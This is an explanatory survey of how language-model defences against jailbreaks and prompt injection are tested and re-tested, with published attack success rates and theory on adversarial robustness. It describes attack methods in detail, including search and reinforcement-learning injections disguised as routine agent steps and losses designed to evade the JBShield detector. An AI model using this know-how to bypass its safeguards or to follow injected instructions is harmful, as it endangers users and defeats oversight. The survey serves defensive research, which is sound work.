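| Test | Mistral-7B, refusal training | Mistral-7B, R2D2 | Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B, refusal training | Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
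| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Attack on embeddings | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| MT-Bench score | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

R2D2 did slightly better than circuit breakers against GCG, the attack it trains on, but circuit breakers did much better against everything else in the table and barely affected helpfulness. This supports the argument for defences that target harmful output instead of particular attacks.

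The 9.6% figure depended as much on the attack as on the defence, however. A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate after a few simple changes to the embedding attack. That attack needs access to the model's weights, so the result doesn't show that a text attack would do as well.

### TrapSuffix: misleading the search

TrapSuffix targets the search algorithm instead of the harmful answer. Du and colleagues chose 100 rare token sequences as traps, then fine-tuned models to steer the attacker's search for a suffix towards them. The training makes suffixes containing a trap look better to an attacker than similar suffixes without one, and makes the gradient favour the trap tokens. But it also limits how far a trap can lower the attacker's loss, so that reaching one shouldn't produce a harmful answer. It also teaches the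 model to respond to traps with harmless text that contains no refusal phrase, so that attacks that stop when the refusals disappear will stop too early.

Du and colleagues tested five attacks on three models, with 100 harmful requests each. They report that TrapSuffix cut the attacks' average success rate from 53% to "below 0.01%", but their results table gives 0.01 as a fraction, which is 1%.

Even the 1% depends on an unusual definition of success. Du and colleagues count an attack as a failure if its suffix contains a trap, even when the model gives the harmful answer, on the grounds that the defender can trace it. They list 124 successful jailbreaks in 1,500 attempts, a conventional success rate of about 8%, and 109 of the 124 contained traps. One attack, designed to produce suffixes that transfer between models, accounts for 91 of the 124. It succeeded in about 30% of its 300 attempts,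 but under the paper's definition its success rate is 0% on all three models.

Traceability could still be useful if a company screened prompts for traps before replying. But Du and colleagues set their threshold so that at least 80% of ordinary text would fall at or below it, which means the screen could wrongly flag up to one in five ordinary prompts.

The effect on helpfulness was mixed. Vicuna-13B's MMLU score fell from 54.6% to 50.4%, while Llama-3-8B lost less than one point. On a test of science questions, Qwen-2.5-7B lost about 4 points and Llama-3-8B gained 6.

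Du and colleagues also tested attackers who knew all the traps and avoided them, and others who ran GCG for up to 4,000 steps. None succeeded, which is encouraging. But the trap-avoiding attack was tested on only 25 requests, and in a similar test GCG broke an undefended model on just 16% of 25 requests, so its failure when avoiding the traps is weak evidence that the defence works.

### What a defence's own trial can show

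Trials run by a defence's own designers are good at revealing failure. GCG still succeeded 95% of the time against Jain and colleagues' fine-tuned model, which was enough to show that the training had not worked. Such trials can also give a reasonable estimate of how much a defence impairs ordinary use, provided that the tests resemble what users do. R2D2's first trial missed the model's refusals of harmless commands because its designers had not tested for them.

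A low success rate is much harder to interpret, as the failures of ARCA and GBDA on Vicuna showed. A defence's designers choose the attacks, the amount of computation and the definition of success, and they have usually spent far longer on the defence than on breaking it. Defeating a new defence can also take a new idea, which the designers may not think of.

Later tests by other teams have often been more informative. The circuit-breaker team found that R2D2 resisted GCG almost as well as first reported (a 7.8% attack success rate, compared with 5.9%), but that it was more vulnerable to other attacks and lost more helpfulness than the original results suggested. These tests weren't fully independent either, because the teams that ran them were promoting competing defences. That could have influenced which weaknesses they looked for, even if their measurements were accurate.

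Image researchers have partly solved this problem with RobustBench, which tests every classifier against the same attacks. RobustBench also generally excludes defences that add randomness or run an optimisation while classifying, because these often make gradient attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust. This rule would exclude retokenisation, which randomly changes how a prompt is split. TrapSuffix is deterministic, but it raises a similar concern because it is designed to mislead the attack's search.

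HarmBench is a similar benchmark for language models, with 18 attack methods and a shared judge. In its first comparison of 33 models, no defence resisted every attack, and no attack broke every model. A fixed list of attacks can't include ones designed for future defences, so RobustBench also invites researchers to submit adaptive attacks, and lowers a classifier's score when one does better than AutoAttack.

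## Re-tests of published defences under stronger attacks

Image researchers invite adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence, because published defences have so often failed against them. Researchers have since re-tested language-model defences in the same way, and most of those have failed too. Re-testing takes more effort for language models than for image classifiers, because nobody has found a text attack that is as reliable as PGD and needs as little compute.

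### The record on images

In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial images. Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences in 2020, and *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the designers of those defences had already tried adaptive attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed image defences that later analysis has shown to be ineffective.

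The most common reason for these false claims is obfuscated gradients, a term from a 2018 paper by Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner. A defence obfuscates gradients when it leaves the network's mistakes in place but spoils the gradient that an attack uses to find them. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value, between 0 and 1, to one decimal place before the network classifies the image. Pixel values of 0.43 and 0.431 both become 0.4, so a tiny change has no effect on the output and the gradient is zero. PGD has no direction to follow, and the network looks robust. But an attacker who can change the value by 8/255 can raise it from 0.43 to 0.461, which rounds to 0.5.

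Athalye and colleagues used a method called BPDA to attack defences that round pixel values. It rounds the pixels as usual when computing the output, but treats the rounding as if it changed nothing when computing the gradient. This gives the attack a useful direction, which the rounding would otherwise remove.

AutoAttack, released in 2020 and used by RobustBench, made testing easier because it needs no manual tuning. Its designers described it as a complement to adaptive attacks, not a replacement.

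### A defence undone by a minus sign

Some published defences still fail for very simple reasons. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) examined Sabre, a defence accepted at IEEE S&P, a leading computer security conference. Sabre filters each input before an adversarially trained network classifies it. Its designers claimed to have cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%.

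The paper already contained warning signs. On a set of speech recordings, accuracy rose from 83.6% without an attack to 95.7% under 20 steps of PGD, which the designers explained by arguing that their filter removes more noise when there is more of it. They also reported about 93% accuracy when an attacker could change every pixel value by up to 0.5, which is enough to turn any picture solid grey.

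Carlini broke the defence, the designers changed the code, and this happened three more times. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10.

| Version of the code | Why the original attack failed | Carlini's change to the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | It used BPDA where the filter already had a good gradient | Remove BPDA | 0% |
| Second | A new rounding step had a gradient that pointed away from adversarial images | Apply BPDA to the rounding | 0%, on a model Carlini trained |
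| Third | A different rounding step made the gradient zero | Skip the rounding while searching | 0% |
| Fourth | Following the gradient raised accuracy, for unknown reasons | Put a minus sign before the step size | 4% |

Carlini seems to have shown the fourth break in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, though he did not name the defence. The classifier was right on 92% of ordinary pictures and nearly all of the attacked ones. After a one-character change to the attack, its accuracy on attacked pictures fell to 5%.

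The dispute was partly about what counts as an adaptive attack. Sabre's designers thought it meant running several standard attacks and keeping the best result for each input, and they left attacks designed against their own defence to future work. They also considered gradient-free attacks outside the scope of their claims. Carlini replied that an attacker who can compute gradients can also choose not to use them.

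Carlini acknowledged in the talk that one badly tested defence is only anecdotal evidence. But image defences are the easiest in the field to check, because a standard attack exists and researchers have written thousands of papers on the subject, so he expected testing to go worse for language models.

### Twelve defences for language models

The largest re-test so far is Nasr, Carlini and colleagues' *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The defences fell into four groups:

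- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks which text to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds an optimised instruction that discourages harmful answers.
- **Training.** This group contains circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign.
- **Filters.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate model to detect attacks.
- **Secret checks.** Data Sentinel tests whether incoming text stops a model from repeating a secret key. MELON runs an agent a second time with a different task and looks for actions that appear in both runs.

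The team had four attacks and chose the most promising one for each defence. The gradient attack was GCG. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model with no safety training read the paper's description of the defence, proposed a prompt, saw the response and a score, and tried again, for up to five rounds per session. Training then made its higher-scoring prompts more likely. In the search attack, another language model rewrote the best attempts so far, for up to 800 queries. In the human attack, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

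Circuit breakers had performed well in its designers' own tests, but a reinforcement-learning attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded on 100% of requests. Schwinn's attack had been equally successful but needed the model's weights, whereas this one used ordinary text and needed only the model's output probabilities to score its attempts.

The Meta SecAlign paper reported that attacks on its prompt injection defence succeeded in 2% of cases on AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which an agent uses tools such as email while attackers plant instructions in what it reads. AgentDojo's attacks are fixed in advance. The search attack succeeded against Meta SecAlign in 96% of cases.

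Nasr and colleagues also ran the search on seven defences that can be added to different models. The table compares the search with AgentDojo's fixed attack on two of the models, using 80 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
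| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, even against the model without any defence, but the search succeeded at least 47% of the time. Many of the successful injections presented the attacker's action as a routine step that the agent had to complete before it could help the user. Repeating the user's request does little against this, because the injected text doesn't appear to compete with the request.

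The reinforcement-learning attack also succeeded on 98% of requests against RPO and in every case against StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it made the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about as well as on an undefended model. Almost every attempt failed early in that run, but the attacker then found a few prompts that partly worked and improved them quickly. A test with a small budget would have stopped before then and made the defence look strong.

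Automated scores can also overstate an attack's success. Against StruQ, the attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which makes any language model more likely to repeat it. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

### People compared with the search attack

Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with the search attack on 29 scenarios, each combining a defence, a model and a task. The search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, and each scenario was broken by at least one person.

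This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try a scenario, while the search had only one run at each and its results varied a lot between runs. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, only slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. So the experiment shows that a crowd of motivated people finds attacks that a single automated run misses, but it is much weaker evidence that a skilled individual is better than the algorithm.

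### What the twelve defences leave out

Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which an agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because injected instructions can't change such a plan and most of the study's attacks would have been certain to fail. They noted that these designs suit only a limited set of tasks. The exclusion was reasonable for a study of attack methods, but the finding that every defence failed therefore applies only to defences that rely on a model to recognise or resist an attack.

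The study also did not include R2D2 or the methods that train a chat model against attacks on its embeddings or activations. Nasr and colleagues compare the failed training defences to image classifiers trained on a fixed set of attacks, which also break easily, and argue that training has to generate new attacks as it goes. The comparison fits StruQ and Meta SecAlign better than the circuit breakers method, which trains on harmful text instead of attacks. The study can't show whether generating attacks during training would hold up against these searches on text.

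### Why text has no equivalent of PGD

Nasr and colleagues used only one gradient attack in their study, GCG, and tested it only on RPO, where it succeeded on 96% of requests. They nevertheless call gradient attacks on text unreliable, because small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably and the attacks are slow and need a lot of tuning. They generally recommend methods that work directly with words.

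A 96% success rate is an odd basis for calling GCG unreliable, and the study can't measure how unreliable it is without results for the other eleven defences. Other evidence does support the claim, including Pandya and colleagues' tests, in which GCG failed almost completely against SecAlign. But gradient methods have improved since then. The agent-written attacks in *Claudini* broke Meta SecAlign in every trial, though they have had little testing as a standard check on new defences.

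Carlini's talk explains why a standard check is harder to build for text. An image defence has the simple goal of giving the picture its original label, and the network's ordinary loss measures progress towards it smoothly. No comparable formula measures whether a reply gives dangerous instructions. Token-forcing loss is used as a substitute, but when an attack fails to produce a particular opening, some other wording might still get the answer. Searching over whole tokens adds to the difficulty.

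Carlini said he could judge an image defence within two days, and doubted that anyone could do the same for a language model defence. He accepted that text might be easier to defend, because it gives an attacker far fewer options than pixels do, but he worried that nobody would be able to tell whether a defence had succeeded.

*AgentDyn* (2026) shows how this uncertainty can affect conclusions. It tested GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 against injections adapted by hand to each scenario. The attacks succeeded only 2.1% to 5.6% of the time, and *AgentDyn* concludes that attack development lags behind defence development. Yet Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 75% of the time against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence. The two benchmarks use different tasks, but a gap this large suggests that the hand-adapted attacks were weak. If so, attacks do lag behind, but the low success rates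 reveal little about how robust the models are.

### Closer to computer security than to image research

Nasr and colleagues argue that testing language-model defences has more in common with computer security than with image research. In security, a system counts as robust if the strongest human attackers, with plenty of computing power, can't reliably break it. Attackers use automated tools, but people usually find the best attacks themselves, except in simple search problems such as guessing passwords.

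A short program running PGD found adversarial images far better than any person could, so researchers came to expect that an algorithm could test defences. They expected the same for language models, where this has mostly proved wrong. Many papers now test a defence on a fixed list of old jailbreaks or with an unmodified attack such as GCG on a small compute budget. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier.

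Based on the comparison, they advise designers to spend time trying to break their own defence by hand, since they know it best, and to make it easy for others to try. Testing can never prove that a defence is robust, only that a serious attempt to break it failed.

### A detector that needed two signals

A re-test of JBShield shows how much the success of an adaptive attack depends on its details. JBShield reads a model's activations at the last token of a prompt and computes two scores, one for harmful content and one for signs of a jailbreak. It flags the prompt only if both scores are above their thresholds. The JBShield paper reported that a version of GCG designed to lower the harmful-content score never succeeded on Llama-3-8B, but it did not describe the attack's loss in detail.

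Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, tried three losses on the same model, with 100 harmful requests:

1. **Suppress refusal.** The first loss pushed the activations away from the refusal direction. The model stopped refusing, but JBShield caught nearly all the prompts, and at most 6.1% of the suffixes succeeded.
2. **Evade the detector.** The second loss targeted JBShield's scores. It worked best when it ignored the jailbreak score and lowered only the harmful-content score, which gave a success rate of 50%.
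3. **Do both.** The third loss combined refusal suppression with the square of the harmful-content score. The square makes the penalty fade as the score approaches zero, so the search can then concentrate on refusal. This reached 53.4%.

The jailbreak score stayed above its threshold for every suffix produced with the third loss, but these suffixes could still evade the detector, because a prompt only has to avoid one of the two signals.

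The improvement from 50% to 53.4% may not be real. Derya and Sunar divide by the number of suffixes each search produced, which was 94 for the second loss and 88 for the third. Each loss gave 47 successes from 100 requests. Lowering the harmful-content score therefore seems to account for the result, and adding refusal suppression made little difference.

JBShield also has a component that adjusts the model's activations when it detects a problem. With that component, the third attack's success rate fell to 30.7%, still well above the 0% originally claimed. The re-test covers only one model, and the attackers needed full access to the model and the detector.

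### Handing the re-test to AI agents

If every new defence needs a new attack, testing will always depend on a small number of experts unless AI agents can do some of the work. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how well agents can break image defences. It narrowed more than 600,000 papers to 211 suitable defences with public code, but most of the code would not run after a few hours' effort. The benchmark uses the 51 implementations that worked, plus 24 simplified ones from a course on breaking defences. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, which it must alter within a set limit. It breaks the defence if it cuts accuracy to less than half of the original.

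The agent works in four steps, and an early version of the paper counted how many of the 51 defences the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got through at each:

| Step | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defended classifier correctly | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Attack with one gradient step | 13 |
| Attack with repeated steps (PGD) | 11 |

Most failures happened before the attack began, often because the code was messy or outdated. Agents that reached the last step never got around obfuscated gradients. Each attempt cost about $0.50 to $4, so the method is cheap, though it often fails.

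In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and several agents combined broke 37%. The combined agents broke 87% of the simplified ones, so much of the difficulty came from the real code. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. *AutoAdvExBench* also warns that a successful attack does not definitively break the original defence, because the benchmark's copies of some defences may be simplified or badly tuned.

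For language models, people helped to generate many of Nasr and colleagues' attacks, which makes the study hard to repeat. Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo partly for this reason. In AutoDojo, a language model looks at earlier injections and how often each succeeded, suggests why they failed, and writes a new one. It gets no other feedback and has a small, fixed number of attempts.

When PIGuard defended an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate rose from 0% with fixed attacks to 28% with AutoDojo. Nasr and colleagues reached 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they also gave their search PIGuard's confidence score, which an attacker can use to see whether a failed attempt was getting closer. The different model and tasks could also explain some of the gap.

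Five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on GPT-4o-mini, but AutoDojo got past all of them except Progent, which restricts what the agent may do. Defences of this kind don't have to recognise an injection, but they depend on the user's intent being clear. That is a serious limitation, because Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when users left the choice of action to the agent, for example by asking it to do whatever a message said.

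### Does it help to make attacks costlier?

A defence that fails against unlimited effort may still be useful if it slows attacks. Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not assess this benefit. They accept that security can rest on the amount of computation an attack needs, as it does in cryptography, but they don't count a defence as secure if a cluster of GPUs could break it in a day. That is the right standard for a system that must never fail. Many people who try to misuse a chatbot will give up much sooner, though, and Nasr and colleagues agree that filters can stop some unsophisticated attackers.

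Their data suggest that the defences often add little work for the attacker. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search needed a median of 13 queries to find a working injection without a defence and 46 with PIGuard, which slowed it most. These medians exclude cases where the search failed, so they understate the protection. But 46 queries is not many for an automated attack, and PIGuard also cut the agent's score on ordinary tasks from 74% to 39%.

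Some defences may be harder for people to break by hand. In the competition, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, and 0.4% succeeded when MELON protected it. Against one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, the success rate was higher with the Protect AI filter (32.5%) than without it (12.8%). Each comparison used a single task, so chance and differences between participants could explain much of the gap in both cases.

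The detector that Derya and Sunar proposed to replace JBShield is the best evidence that a defence can make attacks take more computation. It measures how the activations line up with the refusal direction at three layers and five tokens, and flags prompts whose 15 measurements look unlike those of ordinary harmless or harmful requests. Their strongest adaptive attack on it succeeded only 7% of the time and took 13 times as many steps per request as the attack on JBShield. Including failed searches, an attacker would need about 80 steps per success against JBShield and more than 7,000 against the new detector.

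This is a large increase, but the designers measured it themselves, for one model, and stopped each search after 600 steps. An attacker could also switch methods. The detector caught only 58% of prompts from PAIR, even though PAIR was not set up to evade it.

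## Theory: why attacks exist and what can be guaranteed

Theory could go further than testing by explaining why models are vulnerable or proving that certain attacks can't succeed. Much of it began with image classifiers, and how far it applies to chatbots depends on how similar the two problems are.

### How the two problems differ

An image attack is limited in how much it can change the picture, so that a person would still see the same object and the original label stays correct. For a given picture, classifier and limit, a successful attack either exists or does not.

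Jailbreaks have no natural limit of this kind. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that a suffix can be longer than the request. Harm is also harder to define than a wrong label. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* that people judge it differently depending on culture, age and upbringing.

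| | Image classifier | Chatbot | Whom the difference helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted input | The original picture, slightly changed | Any text, often over several turns | Attacker |
| Successful output | Any wrong label | Forbidden help, in any wording | Unclear |
| Safe answer for every input | None | Refusal | Defender |
| Mistakes an attacker wants | Any change of label | Only harmful requests passing as harmless | Defender |
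| Smallest change | A tiny shift in a pixel value | A whole token | Defender |

The output could help either side, because many different replies would count as harmful, but not just any mistake will do.

The option to refuse is probably the biggest advantage in defending a chatbot. A chatbot that refuses every request is safe, whereas an image classifier has no single label that is correct for every image. But a chatbot that refuses everything is useless, so the hard part is to refuse harmful requests without refusing too many others.

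Having to use whole tokens also makes language models much harder to attack. Schwinn and colleagues measured this protection by letting an attack change a prompt's embeddings by any amount. This attack made Llama-2-7B-Chat begin its reply with the target opening for every harmful instruction in AdvBench, after an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes, whereas GCG typically tests hundreds of thousands of candidates. The embedding attack requires access to the weights, so the protection remains for models whose weights are private.

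### Useful patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that image classifiers are vulnerable because of patterns in their training data. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, such as how furry it looks. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the correct class, and robust if it still does after the worst permitted change δ:

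$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta} \, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Useful features that fail the second condition are called non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, including patterns too faint for people to notice. An attacker can then change the classifier's answer by altering those patterns.

To test this, the team trained classifiers on pictures with apparently wrong labels:

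1. Assign each training picture a new class, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as "dog" for every cat.
2. Use a gradient attack to change the picture slightly, until an ordinary classifier assigns it the new class.
3. Label the picture with the new class, so that what looks like a cat now has the label "dog".
4. Train a new classifier on these pictures and test it on ordinary ones with correct labels.

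| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet (fewer classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| New classes chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| New classes chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The most informative result is in the last row, where the classifier was right on 43.7% of CIFAR-10 pictures. Guessing gives 10%. If it had learned from the visible shapes, it would have called cats dogs and been wrong nearly every time, so the tiny changes must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures. In a reverse experiment, the team rebuilt the training pictures to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on those pictures produced a fairly robust classifier.

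This could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between image classifiers, since models trained on similar data would learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues found that the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from the relabelled pictures.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) does not claim that every adversarial example arises from non-robust features, and it cites work by Preetum Nakkiran, who built some that do not use them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these features are truly useful.

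The explanation only partly fits refusal. Refusal training can reward any cue that separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones, and some of those cues are clearly brittle, like the command phrasing that R2D2's model learned to refuse. But a non-robust feature has to be predictive in ordinary data, and a gibberish suffix resembles little in the training data. Such a suffix may instead exploit a region of possible inputs where training did not constrain the model's behaviour. A closer equivalent of the image experiment would be to train a new model on requests where only the optimised suffixes predict the label, then test it on ordinary requests.

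### When robustness has to cost accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that in some tasks a robust classifier has to lose ordinary accuracy, even with unlimited data. The proof uses an artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature matches the class 95% of the time. Each of the many weak features is mostly noise, with a standard deviation of 1, and leans only slightly towards the correct class.

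Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each leaning 0.03 toward the correct class. Their average has a mean 0.03 on the correct side of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the correct class about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 moves that mean to 0.03 on the wrong side, which makes a classifier that uses this sign wrong about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without this attack.

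Tsipras and colleagues show that no classifier can avoid the problem. If the strong feature is right with probability p, any classifier with an ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ satisfies:

$$\text{accuracy under attack} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

When p is 0.95, the bound is 19δ. A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can then be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can be at most 76% accurate under attack.

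The factor of 19 arises because the attack makes the weak features look exactly as they would in the other class. An attacked input from class +1 with a correct strong feature is therefore indistinguishable from an ordinary input from class −1 with a wrong one, and the classifier has to treat both alike. Such inputs make up 95% of attacked inputs from class +1 but 5% of ordinary inputs from class −1. For each percentage point of ordinary accuracy the classifier loses, its accuracy under attack can therefore rise by at most 19 points.

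Tsipras and colleagues' result depends on a task in which no classifier can be both robust and very accurate, and they acknowledge that people may be both when classifying real pictures. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar task in which a perfect classifier exists but ordinary training doesn't find it. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits errors under attack into ordinary mistakes and boundary errors. In a boundary error, the classifier gets the original input right, but the input lies close enough to the dividing line for an attacker to push it across. The paper's defence, TRADES, balances the two kinds of error and won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions.

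The assumption behind the trade-off looks false for suffix attacks. Adding gibberish to a request does not change its meaning, so a model could in principle ignore the gibberish without becoming less helpful. Circuit breakers barely reduced helpfulness in their designers' tests, which suggests that much of the helpfulness lost to earlier defences could have been kept.

The assumption is more plausible when the right answer depends on the user's purpose. A question about the maximum safe dose of a medicine could come from a nurse or from someone planning to hurt a patient. The user's stated job may help tell them apart, but an attacker can easily lie about it. Relying on this cue makes a model easier to fool, but a model that ignores it has to refuse some nurses or answer some attackers. Better training can't remove this tradeoff if the text contains no more reliable evidence.

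### Superposition

Researchers have recently looked for the source of the vulnerability in how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Because of this overlap, one active feature slightly changes the values the network reads for others. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that this interference stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once, but that attackers can activate combinations of features that natural data never produces.

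Suppose 30 features each overlap with the "dog" feature by 0.1. If an ordinary picture activates two of them at a strength of 1, the reading for "dog" rises by 0.2. An attack that activates all 30 at that strength raises it by 3, without adding anything that looks like a dog. This is similar to the earlier argument about 3,072 small pixel changes, except that here the small effects add up inside the network.

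Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be a major cause of adversarial examples, or even the main one. In toy models, they could control robustness by changing the amount of superposition, and adversarial training also changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, a real image network, they tested only the effect of adversarial training on superposition, so it is less certain that superposition makes real networks vulnerable.

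*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this account to non-robust features. It argues that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, leaving fewer features to fit into the same space. The dropped features also had more interference on average than the remaining ones. The two explanations may therefore describe the same vulnerability, one in terms of the data and the other in terms of the network's internals.

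Language models have a lot of superposition. Llama 3 8B uses 4,096 numbers per token to choose between more than 128,000 possible next tokens, so the directions for different tokens have to overlap. A suffix of arbitrary tokens also seems a good way to activate unusual combinations of features. But Gorton and Lewis's experiments used toy models and an image network, so the idea that GCG suffixes work through interference is still a guess.

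### Rare behaviour that a prompt can bring back

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove, under certain assumptions, that if training makes a behaviour rare but not impossible in a language model, some prompt can bring it back.

They treat the model as a mixture of two text generators, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Before any prompt, the bad one has a small weight α:

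$$P = \alpha P_{-} + (1-\alpha) P_{+}$$

A prompt changes the weights. If the text so far is much more likely to come from the bad generator, the model's continuation will mostly come from it too. The attacker therefore writes sentences in the style of the bad generator, and each one shifts the balance further. The number of sentences needed is at most:

$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

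Here β measures how strongly each sentence points to the bad generator, and ε is the permitted gap between the model's behaviour score and the bad generator's. Suppose β is 5 and ε is 0.1. If the bad generator's initial weight is one in a million, the formula gives 3.5, so four sentences are enough. If training makes the weight a million times smaller, the formula gives 6.3, so seven sentences are enough. Making a behaviour much rarer therefore adds little to the length of the prompt needed to elicit it.

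Some standard safeguards also only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. An instruction to behave well, placed before the conversation, raises the bound on that length in proportion to the instruction's length. Taking the best of n replies adds log n / β to the bound. In a conversation, the model's refusals strengthen the good generator, so the attacker has to write more in total.

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, using text from a copy they had fine-tuned to behave disagreeably. Their fitted curve predicted that the model's behaviour would change after about three sentences, and it did change at a similar length. They also estimated that β was about five times larger for the chat model than for its base version. From this, they conjectured that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish, and so easier to bring back.

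The theorem's weakest assumption is that the model contains a component that behaves badly after every possible prompt and stays distinguishable from the good component however long the text becomes. Any model can be written as a mixture, but not necessarily one with such a component. A model trained with Qi and colleagues' method to break off harmful answers may lack one, because it can return to refusing after several bad sentences. Wolf and colleagues couldn't test the assumption directly because nobody can extract a model's true components, so their experiment used the fine-tuned copy as a stand-in.

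The theorem also covers only the next sentence, while useful instructions for causing harm usually take many. It applies to a system that picks the best of n replies, but not to one that refuses when all n are bad, and the ability to refuse is the main advantage a chatbot's defender has over an image classifier's. The prompts in the proof are sentences in a bad character's voice, which resemble role-play jailbreaks more than the gibberish GCG produces. The result is a good reason not to rely on making bad behaviour rare, but it does not prove that every chatbot can be jailbroken.

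*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) studies a different limit: how much reward a model can gain for a given distance from its base version. Best-of-n sampling is close to optimal by this measure. But Wolf and colleagues prove that it does not rule out a prompt that makes the model misbehave, so a model can be nearly optimal on average and still fail in the worst case.

### Randomised smoothing for images

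A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a model's output. Unlike a test, it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give one that works for any image classifier f. The method classifies many copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and outputs the most common label:

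$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c} \, P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \quad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose the most common label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$. Then no change with a length below R can alter the output, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the pixel values:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With a noise level σ of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, R is 0.64.

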